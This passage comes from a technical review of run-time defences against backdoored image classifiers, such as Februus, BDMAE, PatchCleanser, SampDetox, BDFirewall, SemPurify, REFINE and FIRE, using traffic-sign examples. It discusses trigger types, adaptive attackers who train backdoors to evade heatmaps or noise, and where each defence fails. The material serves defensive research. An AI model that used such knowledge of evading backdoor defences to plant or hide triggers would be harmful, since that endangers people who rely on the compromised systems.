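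Februus was less effective against backdoors that work only on certain source classes. Doan and colleagues built one that let 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset pass as somebody else. Februus reduced its attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, with a recovered accuracy of 83.61%. Doan and colleagues say that a more aggressive setting would reduce the attack further but also lower accuracy. The heatmap may be less concentrated on the trigger because the model's output now depends on both the face and the trigger. This kind of backdoor would suit an attacker who only cares about stop signs. Februus worked much better against several triggers in one model and against a trigger split into separate pieces, keeping the attack success rate at or below 0.32%.

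The Februus paper also considers attackers who know how the defence works and try to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. When backdoors were trained with this as an additional goal, a mild version had little effect on the defence. A strong version weakened the backdoor itself, lowered the model's accuracy and reduced its confidence to under 20%, which a buyer would notice. Disturbing the picture at run time could also distort the heatmap, but a disturbance large enough to do this stopped the trigger from working. The paper therefore argues that a trigger can't be both powerful and hidden from Grad-CAM.

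This argument is reasonable for the attacks tested, but it isn't a proof. Grad-CAM summarises the model's behaviour only roughly, by averaging gradients over one layer, and it may miss some strong influences. The researchers tested training against the heatmap mainly on one dataset, with attacks they designed themselves, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Working from the labels alone

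Februus needs the model's gradients, so a carmaker with a sealed camera module can't use it. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, proposed BDMAE for a defender who sees only the model's label for each image, not a confidence score. The defender also has no clean images from the task and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder instead of gradients. A masked autoencoder is a large network that has learned to fill in missing parts of images, and Sun and colleagues used public versions trained on ImageNet. The autoencoder divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and can restore the general content even with 75% of them hidden. It fills the gaps from context, and a trigger is unrelated to the rest of the scene, so a trigger covered by the mask is unlikely to reappear in the restored image.

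BDMAE hides a random 75% of the patches, restores them, and repeats this 25 times with different masks. From the results it calculates two scores for every patch:

- The image score measures how much the restored patch differs from the original. BDMAE combines the restorations into a picture made entirely of restored patches and compares it with the input using SSIM, a standard measure of similarity between images. A sticker that the autoencoder didn't reproduce stands out.
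- The label score measures how often the model changed its answer when the patch was hidden.

With $m_n$ for mask number $n$ (1 for hidden patches and 0 for visible ones), $\hat{y}$ for the model's original answer, $\hat{y}_n$ for its answer on restoration $n$, and $N$ for the number of restorations, the label score is

$$S^{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_n \neq \hat{y}]$$

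where the last factor is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't.

Each score makes up for a weakness of the other. A single-pixel trigger hardly changes the image score, but a random mask hides it three times out of four, and the label then changes. The flower on the Belgian stop sign would cover at least four patches. A random mask hides all four only about a third of the time, and if part of the flower stays visible, the model may still output "speed limit". Sun and colleagues found that the label score alone became less reliable as triggers grew, while the image score alone worked poorly on single-pixel triggers.

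Both scores are noisy at first, so BDMAE refines them. It hides half of the most suspicious patches, favouring adjacent ones because triggers usually come in one piece. Then it restores the picture and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, it raises the scores of the hidden patches by 0.05 and lowers those of the suspicious patches it left visible. If the prediction stays the same, it does the reverse. It runs this whole procedure ten times for each score.

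Finally, BDMAE averages the two scores and restores the image at five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4. It blends the five restorations into one image and leaves the unsuspicious parts unchanged. If the lowest threshold would remove more than a quarter of the image, BDMAE raises all five. This protects clean images, but it also prevents BDMAE from fully removing a trigger that covers much more than a quarter of the image.

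The whole procedure takes roughly 50 runs of the autoencoder and nearly as many of the model for each image.

### Februus and BDMAE in the same tests

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on German signs with patches of between 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 pixels. Averaged over these triggers, the version with the larger autoencoder had a recovered accuracy of 96.0%, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.4%. Recovered accuracy was 98.3% with a coloured patch of 3 by 3 pixels but 91.8% with a white one, perhaps because a white square looks like a natural part of many signs.

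Februus did far worse in these tests than in the paper that introduced it. Sun and colleagues found that Grad-CAM didn't work well on their deeper networks, so they tried two newer variants instead. With GradCAM++, the attack success rate on German signs was 14.6% and recovered accuracy was 73.9%. With XGradCAM, the figures were 38.0% and 50.9%.

The results depended heavily on the threshold. These are for GradCAM++ and a white patch of 2 by 2 pixels:

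| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (largest cut) | 45.0% | 91.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 65.5% | 79.2% | 18.4% |
| 0.8 (smallest cut) | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.3% |

None of these settings would be acceptable in a car. Doan and colleagues' tuning rule limits the loss of accuracy on clean images to less than 2%. That would have excluded all three, since even the smallest cut lowered accuracy by about 15 points. A still higher threshold might have satisfied the rule, but the attack would then presumably have succeeded nearly every time.

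The two groups tested different things, so the original results were not necessarily a fluke. Doan and colleagues used an 8-by-8 patch for CIFAR-10 and a fairly shallow network for both sets of small images. The patches in the retest were much smaller. A heatmap from the last layer of a network that processes 32-by-32 images may have only about 4 by 4 cells, so a 2-by-2 patch fills only a small part of one cell, and Februus has to cut out much of the sign along with it. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues also tried a shallow network like the original one, and with it Februus recovered 90.0% to 91.2% of triggered images. With VGG16, a deeper network, recovered accuracy was 45.7% using XGradCAM and 77.5% using GradCAM++.

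Sun and colleagues had an interest in Februus performing poorly, but they gave it one large advantage by picking the best threshold for each attack after seeing the results. It seems that Februus can work very well when the heatmap suits the network and the trigger, and that a carmaker would have to check this for its own model, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

Yu and colleagues, who had no stake in BDMAE, confirmed its results on small patches. They tested it on German signs with 2-by-2 patches from two attacks. The attack success rates were 0.30% and 0.34%, and recovered accuracy was about 97% in both cases. On other triggers it did much worse:

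| Trigger on German signs | Attack success rate | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.30% | 97.72% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 14.64% | 77.18% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 17.67% | 54.98% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 98.20% | 1.77% |

The cartoon is the Hello Kitty trigger, which leaves BDMAE no separate region to repaint. Yu and colleagues explain that when BDMAE fails to locate the trigger, its output stays very close to the input and still contains the trigger. Making so few changes protects clean images, but it also lets these triggers through. Sun and colleagues had said from the start that they were aiming only at local triggers.

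Irregular triggers are harder to neutralise than other local triggers. Sun and colleagues found that 21.4% of input-aware attacks on German traffic signs still succeeded when the defence used the smaller autoencoder, and 27.4% when it used the larger one.

BDMAE is also less harmless on large, detailed photographs than on small signs. With the larger autoencoder, Sun and colleagues measured these clean accuracies on subsets of ImageNet:

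| Number of classes | Without BDMAE | With BDMAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.5% | 83.9% |
| 50 | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 100 | 82.3% | 69.5% |

With the smaller autoencoder, clean accuracy on 100 classes fell to 59.0%. A model without any backdoor lost about as much, falling from 82.7% to 69.8% with the larger autoencoder, so the defence itself causes the damage. In a large photograph, a restored patch often differs from the original in fine detail even without a trigger. This raises the image score, and BDMAE then repaints parts of the picture that had no trigger. The loss is probably greater with more classes because the model depends more on small details to tell them apart.

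As with Februus on traffic signs, the model did better on triggered images than on clean ones (73.9% against 69.5% with 100 classes). These comparisons did not include BDMAE on full-size traffic signs, so it is unclear whether the model would lose almost no accuracy there, as on the small German signs, or lose more, as on ImageNet.

### Covering the sticker twice

Neither Februus nor BDMAE comes with a guarantee. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) offers one for a related problem, adversarial patches. It covers parts of the image with blank masks, without repainting them, and uses the model's answers to work out which mask has hidden the patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extended the method to classifiers that give several labels per image. At that time, PatchCleanser was still the leading defence with a guarantee for single-label classifiers.

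The defender first has to decide how large a patch to prepare for. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks in each direction, the spacing $s$ between masks and their width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. These sizes ensure that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For the Belgian stop sign with the flower, $n$ is 224 and $p$ is 32. With the usual 6 by 6 masks, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide, or about 8% of the picture. Exactly one of the 36 masks covers a flower in the centre completely.

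PatchCleanser runs the model once with each of 36 masks. On a clean stop sign, all 36 predictions should be "stop", so PatchCleanser returns "stop". On the sign with the flower, most masks leave the trigger visible and the model predicts "speed limit", but with the mask over the flower it predicts "stop". PatchCleanser then checks each prediction that differs from the majority by keeping its mask in place and adding each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. Because the first mask covers the flower, every prediction is still "stop", and PatchCleanser returns "stop".

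Suppose another mask had covered half the flower and produced the answer "no entry". One of the second masks would then cover the flower and change the answer to "stop", so PatchCleanser would reject "no entry". If it rejects every minority answer, it returns the majority answer.

Xiang and colleagues proved that the result is always right for a given picture if the model can read the clean version of it under any two masks:

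$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the clean picture and $y$ its true label. The proof covers the three ways PatchCleanser can give an answer. The 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and the model then gives the right label. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces a disagreement. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes the second round, so PatchCleanser returns it instead of the majority answer.

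The proof was written for models without backdoors, but it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. It treats the model as a fixed function and lets the attacker put anything inside the patch, including a backdoor trigger of the assumed size, so the guarantee should carry over to backdoored models. A carmaker could check the condition on its own clean, labelled signs without knowing the trigger, and the check would fail if a blank mask set off the backdoor.

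Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image and placed anywhere, Xiang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than a point below that of the undefended model. Certified accuracy was 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, but only 20.5% on ImageNet with a patch covering a quarter of the image. The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed, and certified accuracy falls gradually as the assumed size rises above the real one.

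Xiang and colleagues designed their defence to always give an answer, because an attacker could make an earlier masking method raise an alarm every time.

In Sun and colleagues' tests on backdoors, however, PatchCleanser did badly. On German signs, it averaged 10.0% recovered accuracy and 95.0% clean accuracy. The second round was too strict for these models. Even with the trigger covered, one of the 36 second masks often produced an answer that was neither the true label nor the attacker's. PatchCleanser then rejected the right answer and fell back on the majority, which was the attacker's label. A version Sun and colleagues tried that takes a vote when the answers disagree recovered 80.8% of triggered signs but misread most clean ones. With the white 2-by-2 patch, for example, clean accuracy was 13.8%.

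This is consistent with the proof, which only covers pictures that the model classifies correctly under any two masks. Probably few of the small German signs met that condition. Xiang and colleagues trained their models on partly masked pictures, which makes the models more accurate when part of a picture is hidden. Sun and colleagues apparently used ordinary training, and a carmaker that receives a finished model would be in the same position. A company that can retrain its model could make PatchCleanser much more effective, but it could also try to remove the backdoor at the same time.

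### When the sticker hides the number

None of the three methods can reliably recover a digit that the trigger hides, and better software can't fix this. For example, two German speed limit signs could differ only in their first digit, with one setting a limit of 30 km/h and the other 80. If an attacker covers that digit with the same sticker on both signs, the two pictures become identical. Any method that works from the picture alone must then give the same answer for both, and at least one of the answers will be wrong.

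The German dataset has six two-digit speed limits, from 20 to 80, all ending in zero. If the first digit were hidden and there were no other clues, a method could only guess, and it would be right one time in six if the limits were equally common. The stop sign is much safer, because its shape and colour identify it even when a flower hides half the word.

PatchCleanser's guarantee takes this limit into account. If one of its masks hides the digits of a clean speed-limit sign, the model can't read the sign under some pairs of masks, so the sign doesn't count towards certified accuracy. At run time, though, PatchCleanser still gives an answer for such a sign, with no warning that it is a guess.

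Repainting may make it harder to notice that part of the image is a guess. The discriminators in Februus reward repairs that look real, and a crisp "50" looks more real than a grey smudge, whether or not the sign showed 50. The model may then read the invented number with full confidence. Digits can be lost even when nothing covers them. Sun and colleagues found that DiffPure, which regenerates the entire picture, sometimes failed to restore the numbers on German signs.

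The published results give little evidence of how often a trigger would hide the number on a real speed-limit sign. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a 32-by-32 image covers less than 1% of it and can rarely hide a digit, so a recovered accuracy of 96% or 97% mostly shows that BDMAE can find and remove a small trigger. Gu and colleagues' tests showed that a sticker can reduce accuracy even without a backdoor, and an attacker who understood this weakness would place the sticker on the number. The car would then have to get the speed limit from another source, such as a map or the previous sign.

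## Cleaning the whole image

Cutting and repainting can't remove a trigger that covers the whole sign, as BDMAE's failure against the faint cartoon showed. Any part of the sign left to read still carries part of the cartoon. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness against SIG's wave pattern, with BDMAE recovering only 2.9% of German traffic signs.

A defender can instead alter every pixel without having to find the trigger. But this also damages the image of the sign, and the defender has to repair it without knowing which details belong to the sign and which to the trigger.

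### Blurring and shrinking

A backdoored model responds to a pattern it learned at a certain size and sharpness, and often in a certain place. Blurring smears the pattern, and ShrinkPad changes the pattern's size and position by shrinking and padding the image. Neither method needs access to the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested blurring and ShrinkPad against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the attacks, blurring reduced the attack success rate from 97.9% to 8.0%. But clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 63.6%, and the models gave the true label for only 54.7% of triggered images. ShrinkPad did somewhat better, with an attack success rate of 5.3%, clean accuracy of 71.0% and correct labels for 64.1% of triggered images.

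A gentler transformation does less damage but leaves more of the trigger. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ShrinkPad on the same dataset. Clean accuracy fell by only about seven points, but 13.4% of patch attacks and 34.8% of WaNet warping attacks still succeeded. In a further test, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together as the padding gradually increased.

An attacker can prepare for such defences by shrinking and shifting the triggered pictures during training, so that the model learns to recognise the trigger in any of these forms. Yu and colleagues tested an attack of this type, PhysicalBA. On CIFAR-10 it still succeeded 91.1% of the time after ShrinkPad. (On German traffic signs its success rate fell to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 43.9%, so ShrinkPad was no use there either.)

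### Adding noise and taking it away

Most recent methods repair the damage with a diffusion model, an image generator trained on pictures with added random noise. The model estimates the noise in a picture and removes a little of it. Repeating this step many times can turn pure noise into a realistic new picture. To clean an existing picture, the defender adds a moderate amount of noise and uses the model to remove it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure. It was designed to counter the tiny computed disturbances that fool ordinary models, rather than backdoors.

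If $x_0$ is the original picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy picture after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Now take a clean picture $x^c$ and the same picture with a trigger, $x^p$. Yang and colleagues calculate how distinguishable the two are after $t$ steps, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

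$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\|x^c - x^p\|^2$$

The fraction $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ falls from 9 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9 to 1 at 0.5 and about 0.11 at 0.1. With enough noise, the two pictures become practically the same. The diffusion model has learned only what ordinary pictures look like, so it will most likely restore a sign without a trigger.

But the formula applies to any two pictures, so noise that hides a trigger also hides the difference between a 30 sign and an 80 sign. The formula also adds up the differences over all pixels, so a faint trigger can still be hard to hide if it covers many of them. Shifting every pixel of a 32-by-32 image by 10% of its range counts as much as changing about ten pixels completely.

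Nie and colleagues therefore describe a "sweet spot" with enough noise to remove the disturbance but not the content. Yang and colleagues looked for it on CIFAR-10, with a diffusion process of 1,000 steps in total. These are averages over five attacks with barely visible triggers:

| Steps of noise | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.1% | 62.5% | 27.6% |
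| 10 | 91.2% | 78.7% | 13.0% |
| 20 | 90.7% | 86.4% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 82.3% | 83.0% | 1.7% |

Beyond 20 steps, more noise brought no further protection and only damaged the pictures.

The diffusion model's training images also matter. In a test on photographs of faces, Yang and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 92.1% with a diffusion model trained on the same set of faces, but 55.5% with one trained on ImageNet's general photographs. Further training on faces raised the second figure to 88.6%. A carmaker would probably need a diffusion model trained on road signs, for which it could use its own clean footage.

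### ZIP and the blurred trigger

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ZIP, which blurs the image and then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. If the image shows a road sign, the model has to restore the details of that sign, not those of another plausible sign.

Let $A$ be the blurring operation, for example one that averages each block of four pixels, and $A^\dagger$ the operation that spreads each average back over its block. Any picture $x$ then splits into two parts:

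$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x$$

A picture can be split into a blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removes. ZIP starts from pure noise and generates a new picture step by step. At each step, it brings the new picture's blurred version closer to that of the camera's picture, while the diffusion model fills in the fine detail. The result should therefore look like the original sign when both are blurred.

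The camera's picture also contains the trigger, so a blurred version of it can remain in the output. Shi and colleagues show that the output of their basic method contains $A^\dagger A p$, where $p$ is the change that the trigger makes to the picture. They expect this to be harmless in most cases, because many triggers consist of fine detail. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels would blur to grey, but a yellow Post-it would mostly stay yellow, because the average of yellow pixels is yellow.

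To weaken what remains of the trigger, Shi and colleagues also guide the process with a greyscale copy of the picture and average the two results. They gradually reduce the influence of both copies, so the diffusion model is less constrained in the last steps.

Four groups have since tested ZIP against small patches on CIFAR-10, including Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*. Their results could hardly differ more:

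| Tested by | Attack success rate with ZIP | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.9% | 82.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 7.2% | 86.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 19.1% | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 81.1% | 17.3% |

The diffusion model may explain the gap between the results of Yang and colleagues and those of Li and colleagues. Yang and colleagues gave ZIP the same diffusion model that they used for their own method, while Li and colleagues used the general one that ZIP's designers recommend. Patch size can't explain the gap, because both groups used patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Yu and colleagues used a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, which should be easier to remove than a larger one.

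*BadToken* (2025) reports a similar failure on a different kind of model, LLaVA, which describes pictures in words. ZIP only partly weakened the backdoor, and patches in particular were still recognisable after cleaning.

### More noise where the trigger is

Twenty steps of noise don't remove every trigger. Yang and colleagues tested ten attacks, using 200 pictures for each, and measured how much the trigger changed the picture's structure and how much noise it took before the model stopped giving the attacker's label. All the triggers that withstood a lot of noise were also highly visible. A defender could therefore use light noise against the faint triggers and look for the resistant ones.

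SampDetox cleans an image in two rounds. In the first, it adds 20 steps of noise to the whole picture and removes the noise with a diffusion model. It then compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. The diffusion model restores ordinary parts of a sign almost unchanged, but it changes a trigger more because it has never learned to generate one. In the second round, SampDetox adds noise wherever the two pictures differ, up to 120 steps where they differ most, and removes that noise too.

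The second round helps greatly against strong triggers. On CIFAR-10, it raised recovered accuracy from 35.5% to 90.0% against TrojanNN, whose trigger here was a white apple, and from 9.5% to 65.1% against SIG's wave pattern. SIG remained the hardest of the ten attacks, probably because its pattern is strong and covers the whole picture, so SampDetox has to add heavy noise almost everywhere.

On German traffic signs, SampDetox had an average recovered accuracy of 86.2% and an attack success rate of 3.8% over the ten attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 94.8%. But when Yu and colleagues ran it on the same dataset, clean accuracy was 51.9% and recovered accuracy 47.0%. They gave the defences no clean images from the task, so their diffusion model had probably never been trained on traffic signs. The drop is about as large as the test on faces would suggest. SampDetox may therefore work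 quite well for a carmaker that has its own pictures of signs, but very poorly for anyone who doesn't.

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat SampDetox, their own method, by adding noise to the triggered pictures during training so that the backdoor would withstand it. With WaNet, the strongest noise setting ruined the attack even without a defence. With a patch trigger, the attack succeeded 82.1% of the time without SampDetox and 2.3% with it.

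SampDetox is much weaker against triggers that look like ordinary picture content, because its diffusion model can generate such content and tends to preserve it. One attack, CBA, uses a combination of two natural images as its trigger. SampDetox reduced the attack's success rate only from 90.2% to 37.3%, and the classifier gave the true label for 38.5% of triggered pictures.

### Three kinds of trigger, three stages

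Li and colleagues object to the way SampDetox judges visibility. It looks at the whole picture, so a tiny patch counts as barely visible even though it completely replaces the pixels it covers. SampDetox may then add too little noise to destroy it. Their own method, BDFirewall, sorts triggers by what they do to the area they cover, and removes each class in a separate stage:

| Visibility | How the trigger enters the picture | Attacks tested | Average recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
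|---|---|---|---|
| High | Replaces pixels | BadNets, input-aware, TrojanNN, LC | 84.9% |
| Semi | Mixes with the whole picture | Blended cartoon, LF, SIG | 76.2% |
| Low | Changes pixels almost imperceptibly | ISSBA, BPP, WaNet, WaveAttack | 84.7% |

The first stage resembles BDMAE but doesn't use the backdoored model. Li and colleagues paste random shapes onto clean pictures and train a network to mark the areas the shapes don't cover. They train it to find clean areas because these have more in common with each other than unknown triggers do. A second network then repaints whatever the first has not marked as clean.

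The second stage turns the usual idea of noise removal around. Li and colleagues blend random patterns into clean pictures at strengths between 10% and 40%. They then train a network to treat the picture as the noise, remove it and output only the pattern. For a clean picture, the network should output nothing. If $f$ is this network and $x$ the incoming picture, the cleaned picture is simply

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - f(x)$$

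With the Hello Kitty trigger on a stop sign, $f$ would ideally output the faint cartoon and leave out the octagon.

The third stage adds 20 steps of noise and removes them, as in SampDetox's first round.

The order matters because the noise blurs the sharp edges that reveal a patch. When Li and colleagues ran the third stage first, recovered accuracy against a patch on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.7% to between 60% and 63%. The first stage alone recovered 90.7% of the patched images, six points more than all three together. But the blended cartoon still succeeded 99.4% of the time against the first stage alone, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to run all three.

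Li and colleagues report that, averaged over three datasets, BDFirewall lowered the attack success rate by 33.25 percentage points and raised recovered accuracy by 29.64 points, each compared with the better of ZIP and SampDetox. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first two classes of trigger, for which recovered accuracy rose by an average of 44 points. For barely visible triggers, it rose by less than 2 points.

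The gain also depends on how badly the older methods did in these tests. SampDetox's original evaluation included ten of the same attacks on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, and reported an average recovered accuracy of 84.2%. Li and colleagues measured only about 50% for SampDetox and 82.6% for BDFirewall. If the original figures are right, BDFirewall is no more accurate than SampDetox on this dataset. The attack settings may differ, and each group had a reason to present its own method well, so a test by a third group would be stronger evidence than either.

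None of BDFirewall's tests used traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.7%. When Li and colleagues trained the cleaning networks on CIFAR-100 instead, clean and recovered accuracy each fell by about another five points, so BDFirewall also benefits from training on clean pictures similar to those it will process.

In principle, BDFirewall fails completely against one attack, in which the model misclassifies every green car. The colour is a real property of the car, so there is no added pattern to find. Li and colleagues consider such attacks a narrow class because the attacker can't add the trigger to whichever picture they choose.

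### Restoring the picture from a description

The methods so far all risk changing what the picture shows. Yu and colleagues designed SemPurify to prevent this by recording the picture's content before blurring it. A separate tagging model, the Recognize Anything Model, describes the incoming image with a list of tags and a semantic embedding, which is a long list of numbers that captures finer detail. SemPurify then blurs the picture, and a text-to-image diffusion model restores it, guided by the blurred picture and both descriptions.

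This works only if the trigger doesn't also fool the tagging model. In one example, the trigger made the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog, but the picture's tags still included "church", "tower" and "spire", along with two new ones, neither related to dogs. The tagging model has no backdoor, so it treats the trigger as just an odd detail in the picture.

Yu and colleagues compared six methods on German traffic signs. These are averages over five attacks, and the models' clean accuracy without any defence was 98.1%:

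| Method | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemPurify | 90.8% | 85.8% | 2.4% |
| ZIP | 81.3% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| BDMAE | 97.3% | 65.7% | 26.2% |
| SampDetox | 51.9% | 47.0% | 5.3% |
| ShrinkPad | 51.4% | 44.7% | 8.5% |
| DataElixir | 94.8% | 34.3% | 13.6% |

SemPurify has the best average recovery, but with it a car would misread about 92 of every 1,000 clean signs instead of 19.

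The average also hides which triggers SemPurify is good at. Here it is next to BDMAE, with recovered accuracy for each attack:

| Trigger on German signs | SemPurify | BDMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 92.8% | 97.7% |
| Small patch trained to survive transformations (PhysicalBA) | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 84.6% | 55.0% |
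| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 81.0% | 1.8% |

BDMAE did better against both patches and about equally well against warping, and it damaged clean signs far less. SemPurify's advantage comes entirely from the last two triggers, which are much harder to use against a car than a sticker is. A carmaker that mainly worries about stickers would do better with BDMAE, at least on small cropped signs. SemPurify is more useful if the company also has to expect tampering inside the vehicle.

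The tags contribute less than the embedding. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the embedding alone recovered 83.4% of patched images, while the tags alone recovered 69.2%. Adding the tags to the embedding helped most against a trigger that is a meaningful picture, a faint blue elephant, raising recovered accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7%. The tags probably help even less on speed-limit signs, since a tag such as "traffic sign" would be the same for 30 and 80.

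DataElixir shows that diffusion cleaning can fail badly on live images. It tries to detect which images carry a trigger and cleans only the ones it flags, which explains its high clean accuracy. On German road signs with a patch trigger, the attack success rate was 2.5%, but the model gave the true label for only 41.7%, so cleaning had mostly replaced the attacker's label with another wrong one. WaNet attacks on the same signs still succeeded 56.1% of the time.

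DataElixir is meant mainly for cleaning poisoned training sets, which is easier in one respect than cleaning images at run time. If cleaning spoils some training pictures, the model can still learn to read signs from the others, whereas a car has to read the particular sign in front of it. Yang and colleagues also used SampDetox to clean the CIFAR-10 training pictures before training. They left the test pictures alone, and each of the ten attacks succeeded about 2% of the time or less.

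Results from one use don't show how well cleaning works in the other. If an attack survives the cleaning of training data, the cleaning left enough of the trigger for a new model to learn. But a model that learned the original trigger might not respond to the cleaned version. Success on training data also doesn't show that a car could read a cleaned sign.

### Changing what the labels mean

Chen and colleagues argue that all methods of this kind face the same trade-off. The same model has to give the cleaned picture the same label as before, so the picture has to keep the features the model relies on. As long as the defender can't separate the sign's features from the trigger's, preserving the sign's features also preserves the trigger's.

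They support this with a theorem. Let $F$ be the model, $x$ a picture, $\tilde{x}$ the transformed picture and $K$ the number of classes. Let $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ be the distributions of the model's internal features before and after the transformation, and $W_1$ a measure of the distance between them. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x) - F(\tilde{x})\|_2 \le 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\; W_1(\mu, \tilde\mu)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the transformation. In words, a transformation that barely moves the features can't change the model's answers much. A defence must therefore move the features of triggered pictures a long way.

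The theorem doesn't prove the other half of the argument, that accuracy on clean pictures has to fall. It only sets an upper limit on the change, and the features could move a long way without changing the model's answers. A method could also alter triggered pictures heavily and clean ones hardly at all, as BDMAE does with small patches on German road signs. The experiments show the trade-off for blurring and shrinking, but it doesn't have to hold for every method.

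One approach is to reconstruct the trigger first and then train a network to remove that pattern. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, BTI-DBF, on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed a patch trigger well and reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%. For a blended trigger, the reconstruction looked quite different from the real one, and 61.5% of attacks still succeeded.

REFINE changes the meaning of the model's labels. For example, the defender might decide that "no entry" will now mean "stop", that "speed limit" will mean "roundabout", and so on for every class. The defender then trains a network to redraw each incoming picture so that the backdoored model labels stop signs "no entry", which a fixed table translates back into "stop". The redrawn picture no longer needs to look like a stop sign, so the network can change it far more than blurring could, and its training doesn't reward it for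 preserving the trigger.

The backdoored model stays unchanged. The defender needs clean pictures similar to the training data but no labels, because the model's predictions on these pictures serve as labels. A second part of the training keeps redrawn pictures of the same class similar to each other and different from those of other classes.

REFINE kept the attack success rate below 3% in all tests of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of ImageNet. One of these attacks, BATT, uses a rotation of the whole picture as its trigger, so the picture contains no foreign pattern. On CIFAR-10, BATT succeeded 100% of the time against ShrinkPad and BDMAE, 98.9% against ZIP and 1.2% against REFINE. REFINE lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by less than three percentage points in every test.

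Chen and colleagues also tested REFINE against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor alongside a simulated version. The attack still succeeded only about 1% of the time, probably because the attacker can't know which table of labels the defender will choose.

These impressive numbers may not mean that the model classifies triggered pictures correctly. If the trigger on a stop sign survives the redrawing completely, the model outputs the attacker's label, "speed limit", and the table translates it into "roundabout". The attack counts as failed, but the car still doesn't stop. Any table that gives every label a new meaning would make such an attack count as failed.

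When Chen and colleagues removed the table and trained the network to keep the original labels, six of the seven attacks succeeded between 63% and nearly 100% of the time. With the table, all seven succeeded less than 2% of the time. The table may have allowed the network to destroy the trigger, as they argue, or it may partly have relabelled the attacker's answer. Recovered accuracy would distinguish the two explanations, but their main results include only clean accuracy and the attack success rate.

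## Correcting the signal inside the model

All the methods so far change the picture and then let the model classify it. FIRE, which Ahlers and colleagues published in February 2026, instead changes the numbers inside the network. Each layer of a network represents a picture as a long list of numbers, or a point in what researchers call feature space. The method is based on the idea that a trigger moves this point in nearly the same direction whatever the picture shows. A yellow note would then shift a stop sign and a roundabout sign by about the same amount. A defender who knew that direction could subtract it without knowing what the trigger looks like or where it is.

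### Estimating the direction

With pairs of pictures, each with and without the trigger, the direction would simply be the average difference between the two points. A car has no such pairs, so FIRE combines two rougher estimates. The first is the mean of the flagged pictures minus the mean of some clean ones:

$$b_{\text{diff}} = \mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}$$

The second compares each flagged picture with a copy of itself that FIRE has blurred and recoloured slightly. Ahlers and colleagues rely here on an earlier finding that such changes damage a trigger more than they damage the real content of a picture. If so, the difference between a flagged picture and its copy should consist mostly of the trigger:

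$$b_{\text{aug}} = \mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}$$

FIRE mixes the two and subtracts the result from the point $x$ that represents the current picture:

$$b = \lambda\, b_{\text{diff}} + (1-\lambda)\, b_{\text{aug}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - \alpha b$$

Ahlers and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 1. The rest of the network then processes $\tilde{x}$ as usual.

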